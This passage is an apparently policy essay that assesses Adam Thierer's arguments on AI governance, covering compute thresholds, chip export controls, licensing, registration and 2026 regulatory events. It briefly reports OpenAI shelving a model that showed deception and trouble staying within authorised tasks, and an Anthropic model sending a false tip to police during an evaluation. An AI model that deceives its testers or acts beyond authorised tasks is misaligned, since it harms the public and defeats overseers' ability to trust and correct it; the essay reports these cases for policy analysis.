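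These laws refute the claim that nobody could write a usable threshold. They do not resolve Thierer's doubt about international enforcement, because each applies within one jurisdiction or market and none forbids training above its threshold. A threshold that triggers paperwork can also be crude, because if it covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer loses some time and money, whereas a ban would stop useful work altogether.

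Falcon-180B shows how much the exact compute threshold matters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Falcon has 180 billion parameters, and its developers reported using 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Falcon, which Thierer offered as proof that control was hopeless, would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

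### Chip export controls

Thierer accepts one form of compute control, export restrictions, which he thinks can be useful if governments tailor them narrowly and aim them at clearly hostile states. He finds them easier to justify for Iran or North Korea than for China, where American companies do much more business. He expects evasion as other sellers emerge, and he thinks compute controls will probably need several countries to act together to have a chance of working.

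The claim that nobody can meaningfully control compute is hard to reconcile with the claim that denying chips to an adversary is useful. Export controls work only if chips are scarce and traceable enough for a government to keep some buyers from getting them. Thierer could reply that slowing one rival is a far smaller task than limiting every developer on earth. That distinction is fair, and it also makes political sense, since a government gains an advantage by restricting its rivals but gives one up by restricting itself. But the reply concedes that governments can control the hardware to some degree. The remaining dispute is over how much delay a control can cause and who would agree to it.

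Recent experience supports parts of both positions. Chinese laboratories used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, the sort of evasion Thierer expected. The United States then moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

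The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). This is a worst-case forecast, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Still, Moonshot would have little reason to expect so long a delay if it could easily get equivalent computing power elsewhere.

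Moonshot matters beyond China because it publishes *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 its Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training data (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026).

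A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore soon be available to everyone. Chip controls could delay this, giving software companies more time to repair the flaws that such models can exploit. But the controls could not prevent access permanently, and Thierer's pessimism on that point is justified.

### Does counting chips require watching people?

Thierer argues that officials would have to monitor scientists in real time and judge every possible application of their work, because the science behind good and bad uses is largely the same. Researchers who feared for their trade secrets might abandon useful projects, including the protective technologies that Bostrom wants to speed up. Thierer also expects the same refusals and cheating that he predicts for a pause. The surveillance would give governments the means to control communication and movement, and he likens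 it to American proposals in the 1990s to give officials back doors into encrypted systems.

Bostrom shares Thierer's fear of tyranny. He warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because no alternative would survive to show people a better way. Thierer told the Brookings panel that people should avoid totalitarian controls on technology "at all cost", but he rejects this reasoning when others apply it to AI. A remote chance of tyranny is no better a reason to forbid a register of data centres than a remote chance of catastrophe is to forbid a model. Thierer would need to show how the register was likely to lead to tyranny.

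*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), published a month after the panel and not as a reply to Thierer, allows a more concrete test. Miotti and Wasil called for a worldwide ban on training with more than 10²⁴ operations. Only one international laboratory, which they named MAGIC, would be allowed to exceed this cap. Developers whose models fell between the cap and a second, lower threshold would have to prove them safe to a regulator. Smaller projects would be free of MAGIC's control. States that stayed out would face sanctions and restrictions on advanced chips.

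Miotti and Wasil argue that inspectors could concentrate on a few major data centres, because frontier training uses different hardware from what consumers buy. This is convincing when the threshold for oversight is high. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to have owners of very large AI clusters report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at their peak. Officials could compile such a register of buildings and machines without reading scientists' messages. Finding concealed clusters would take more effort, but officials could check chip sales and electricity use before they needed to watch individuals.

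Miotti and Wasil chose a much lower cap of 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size needs only 325 H100s for 90 days, or about 80 for a year, so inspectors would have to look well beyond a few giant data centres. They also expect to revise the cap as better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous. If the cap kept falling, it would eventually cover a roomful of consumer cards, and enforcement would begin to require the intrusion that Thierer fears. A limit on the largest runs might therefore be tolerable for some years and oppressive later, which is a strong reason to give any such law an expiry date.

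Thierer's fear of concentrated power also applies to MAGIC. At the panel he ridiculed the idea of an "AI island" where governments would put all the most powerful systems, and MAGIC closely resembles it. Officials would also have a "kill switch" to halt training and withdraw models already in public use, and would test it in regular drills. Miotti and Wasil say MAGIC would bring democratic oversight, but they do not explain how citizens could remove its leaders or contest a shutdown. Whoever controlled MAGIC would have sole lawful access to the world's most capable AI, even if inspectors only checked chips.

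## Licensing or decentralised governance?

Since 2023, the most debated of the much milder alternatives to MAGIC has been *licensing*, which requires a developer to get an authority's approval before it trains or releases a model. Thierer's study has no section on licensing. He attacks "unlawfulness by default" and mentions prior approval for very large models, but says little else about it, probably because he was writing too early. His notes give access dates for web pages as late as 7 May 2023, and the big companies made their licensing proposals later that month.

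On 16 May Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured licences for the most powerful models. Microsoft also backed licensing on 25 May. Fortune (2023) reported that the company wanted licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them, as well as a new agency and "know your customer" checks like those banks make. Microsoft also asked the government to build on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, which Thierer praises in his study.

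Thierer answered on 29 May with an essay on Medium, *Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control*. A week later he and Neil Chilson, who now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, published *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it in the United States.

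### What approval would cost

Chilson and Thierer argue that a separate agency makes sense only where a subject needs its own specialists. AI has a common technical core, but judging its use in policing takes different knowledge from judging its use in music, and existing agencies already have most of that knowledge. A single agency covering every use of AI, they argue, would have to regulate the whole economy and would become a "shadow legislator".

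This is a strong objection to an agency for all of AI, but a weaker one to Microsoft's plan, which would have left most applications to existing law. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network does not depend on which industry uses it, and a transport regulator is poorly equipped to assess that.

They also worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Established firms help write the first rules and gain if those rules cost their rivals more. The companies' positions in 2023 only partly fit this account. OpenAI and Microsoft, which were partners, asked for licences, but Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies, according to Axios (2023), and IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Open-source developers had the most to lose, because anyone can copy and alter an open model, so nobody controls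 it well enough to hold the licence. Thierer called LLaMA, Meta's open model, the "canary", meaning an early warning for open-source AI.

Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, revived the drug comparison in 2026 when he said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like a drug. Chilson and Thierer replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that the drug approval process itself leads to deaths. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure. They cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. They argue that officials are too cautious because people blame them for a drug that kills but not for one that comes late.

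That bias is real, but developers have the opposite one, since they earn money from a release and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. The comparison with drugs is also unfair in one respect. Chilson and Thierer compare the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts, but research and clinical trials take up most of those years. The FDA aims to complete an ordinary review in about ten months.

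The length of the review matters a great deal. Suppose that a new model is worth B dollars a day more to its users than the one they already have, that a review takes d days, and that it has a probability q of preventing a disaster costing H. The review is worthwhile if

q × H > d × B

If each day of delay costs $100 million in lost benefits, a 30-day review costs $3 billion. Against a disaster costing $1 trillion, the review pays for itself if it has at least a 0.3 per cent chance of preventing one. A 300-day review would need a 3 per cent chance. Nobody knows the actual chance, so this calculation cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that the FDA's record is a much better argument against slow approval than against requiring approval at all.

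Chilson and Thierer add that a licence for software that produces text may be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, had argued otherwise in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), which was not a reply to them. He reasons that no person chose or meant the particular words a model produces.

American car and product regulators mostly judge outcomes rather than design, as Thierer wants AI regulators to do, and they can order a recall when a defect appears. This approach suits products that fail on a limited scale and that the maker can withdraw, but a developer can't recall a model such as Falcon once people have downloaded it.

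### The decentralised alternative

Thierer would have many bodies manage the risk together, with none in overall charge. His plan has several parts:

- Governments and developers would talk constantly, to build trust and give each other the chance to step back in a crisis.
- *Polycentric governance*, meaning oversight shared among many public and private bodies, would follow the example of the internet. Groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force agree on standards by "rough consensus", try them out in working software and keep revising them.
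- *Soft law*, meaning norms and standards that no court directly enforces, would supply the content. Professional and standards bodies have already written much of it.
- Coordinating committees, an idea he takes from the scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, would keep these scattered efforts in step.
- An international body modelled on the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization could draft voluntary practices and perhaps award seals of approval to developers who follow them.
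- Small coalitions, such as the Quad of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, would go ahead where larger groups fail.
- Developers would watch for new dangers, since they are often the first to see them, and would build their own culture of safety.

The internet precedent makes decentralised governance look more effective than it would be for AI. Owners have a reason to follow internet standards, because a computer that ignores them cannot exchange data with the others. But a developer who skips a safety test still has a working model, which reaches customers sooner. The collective action problem that Hendrycks described therefore affects safety norms far more than it affected internet protocols.

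The IAEA fits even less well. Thierer calls it and the aviation body quasi-autonomous nongovernmental organisations, but governments created both by treaty, and IAEA inspectors have legal rights of access in most countries. Elsewhere in the study he cites the IAEA's troubles to show how hard global control is. He could consistently want its standards without its inspectors, because he is sceptical of global bodies that give orders, not of ones that advise. But without inspectors, the new body could not tell whether anyone followed its advice. He suggests that it might "even enforce" voluntary practices, but he does not explain how, or say who would join or fund it.

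Thierer acknowledges that his voluntary system involves some compulsion. He told the Brookings panel that companies' promises at the White House are "not really all that voluntary", because officials can threaten them with something worse, and he thought some of this pressure was fine. Soft law therefore depends on a government that can find out when companies break their promises and could impose hard law if they did.

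### Registration first

Gillian Hadfield's proposal at the panel addressed that need. She agreed with Thierer that existing regulators, and courts that award damages, already cover much of AI. But she thought they lacked adequate rules for systems that act on their own in markets and politics, and that their methods could not keep pace with a technology they could barely observe.

Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that nobody could sell or buy the services of a frontier model until its developer had registered it with a national agency. The developer would disclose the model's size, training data, known abilities and the tests it had undergone. The agency could remove a model from the register if the developer supplied it to forbidden users. Hadfield compared the requirement to register with the rule that a company must register before it does business. She called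 the register a "seed crystal" for a full regulator, and expected licences to follow once people knew what to require.

Thierer conceded more than his tone suggested. He was "all right with certain types of registration" and would not argue against transparency, although he wanted to protect trade secrets and security. He answered Hadfield's complaint about visibility by saying that AI was already unusually well studied. Representative Ted Lieu was doubtful because he thought officials already knew which companies could train such models. Hadfield replied that knowing the companies was not enough, because developers no longer published the kind of details they had given about older models such as GPT-3.

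The power to strike models off makes her register a weak form of licence. Its default differs from the FDA's, since a developer may sell a registered model at once and the agency has to find a reason to stop it. Thierer could accept that default, but he would find it harder to accept the register as a first step towards licensing.

Either system could produce badly drafted rules. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawyers may propose technically impossible rules and computer scientists may propose illegal ones.

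Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued for going further in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (2023), which was not a reply to Thierer. He wanted governments to have visibility into AI development and the power to stop a company from building a dangerous system. A register provides the visibility, but if it reveals a model that deceives its testers, officials still need the legal power to keep that model off the market.

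### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, shows where these systems differ in practice. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), cited newspaper reports that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

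Much of the credit can go to the decentralised governance Thierer favours. OpenAI set its own standard, tested the model and held it back without an official ordering it to. It also bore the burden of doing so, and says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But OpenAI could have chosen a lower standard, and a competitor with a lower one could have released a model that behaved just as badly.

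With a register, the government might have learned of the test results before the newspapers did. But under Hadfield's version, a company must register a model when it offers the model's services to others. OpenAI could therefore have kept GPT-6.1 Astra for its own staff without registering it, unless the law also covered internal use.

A licence to release would have made no difference to this model, because OpenAI would not have applied for one. A licence to train would have come too early, since nobody could test the model for deception before it existed. Either would have delayed the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released it in mid-November, and a 30-day review starting then would have moved the release to mid-December. Licensing would have helped if a less careful company had seen the same results and wanted to go ahead. The value of a licence therefore depends on how many such companies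 there are at the frontier, which cannot be judged from OpenAI's good conduct in one case.

### Harms that come to light late

Thierer's system relies on people noticing failures. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam, so it did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026). Anthropic disclosed this case and others that month, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

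Anthropic's response is an example of learning by error as Thierer describes it. The delay partly supports Hadfield. A register would not have revealed the tip, because Anthropic had not noticed it and so could not have disclosed it. A duty to report incidents would have helped only after Anthropic found out. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that important limits on the European duty could let serious incidents go unreported, and that American state laws may be no better equipped. Outside inspectors with access to Anthropic's logs might have found the tip sooner.

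The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, provides better evidence for Thierer's view that existing agencies can act. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. None of this required a new law. But it began only that summer, and its powers concern how companies treat consumers, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a model that misleads the police.

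The probe also weakens the distinction between regulating outcomes and regulating design. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it could have to change how it designs its models as a result. Thierer has worried about the FTC before. He published *The FTC Looks to Become the Federal AI Commission* in July 2023, two months before he told the Brookings panel that the FTC was one reason no new regulator was necessary.

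### Licensing without a licensing law

In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Winter and Bullock answered Thierer by name, though they addressed his general outlook rather than the study. They share his dislike of FDA-style licensing and his doubts about governments' ability to predict technology. But they argue that a hands-off policy tacitly assumes AI will never become extremely powerful. In their view, nobody would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and if AI became comparably important to armies, governments would certainly step in. An unprepared government would then act harshly or incompetently. They want governments to spend heavily now on expertise and information, because institutions take years to build.

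Events two months later proved them right. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an order President Trump signed on 2 June invites developers to submit unreleased frontier models for government review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this the order's most important clause. Within weeks, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request.

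Critics with very different politics described the result in similar terms. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it "de facto licensing", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used almost the same words. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Fortune (2026) reported that legal experts doubted export controls could properly cover models that customers reach over the internet. It also quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs".

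R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) records that Thierer and Chilson condemned "this escalation of government intervention". They could reasonably call the intervention proof that officials abuse discretion. But the United States had no licensing statute, as they had wanted, and two leading developers still had to wait for permission on unpublished terms. A statute could at least have set out criteria and a right of appeal. It would have been worse only if the government would otherwise have left the models alone, which is hard to believe given its alarm over Mythos's hacking abilities.

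### Amodei's plan and the moratorium on state laws

Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined such a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, but not every project would need approval, so the plan lies between Hadfield's register and an FDA for AI.

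David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Chilson and Thierer's 2023 argument explains the suspicion, since a leading company is proposing rules that it can afford and a newcomer perhaps cannot. But the leaders would lose most from the waiting period, because they have the strongest models to use and their rivals would have time to catch up. The charge would be more convincing if the final law covered small developers or forbade open models. Amodei's self-interest is a good reason to read the details closely, but it does not reduce the risks he describes.

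Thierer has meanwhile moved from resisting new federal rules to asking for one. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period moratorium", during which governments would hold off on regulating AI. He pressed the idea on a House working group the next year, as he explained in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). The House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing many state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer then urged Congress to set a national framework promptly, before the states adopted European-style rules. He still opposes strict controls. In September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence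 Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

The moratorium is in tension with Thierer's study, in which he recommends polycentric governance partly because it allows "experimentation with diverse policies and approaches". States that pass different AI laws are experimenting in this way. He has a fair answer, which is that a developer can decline a voluntary standard but not a state law, and that a California law affects products sold everywhere. That is a good reason for Congress to replace state rules on frontier models with a national one, but not to suspend them while it has nothing to put in their place.

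A national framework would also be risky for him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) calls a "decisive shift". If the new Congress overrides state laws but writes national rules similar to those Amodei proposes, developers will have no state with lighter rules to move to.
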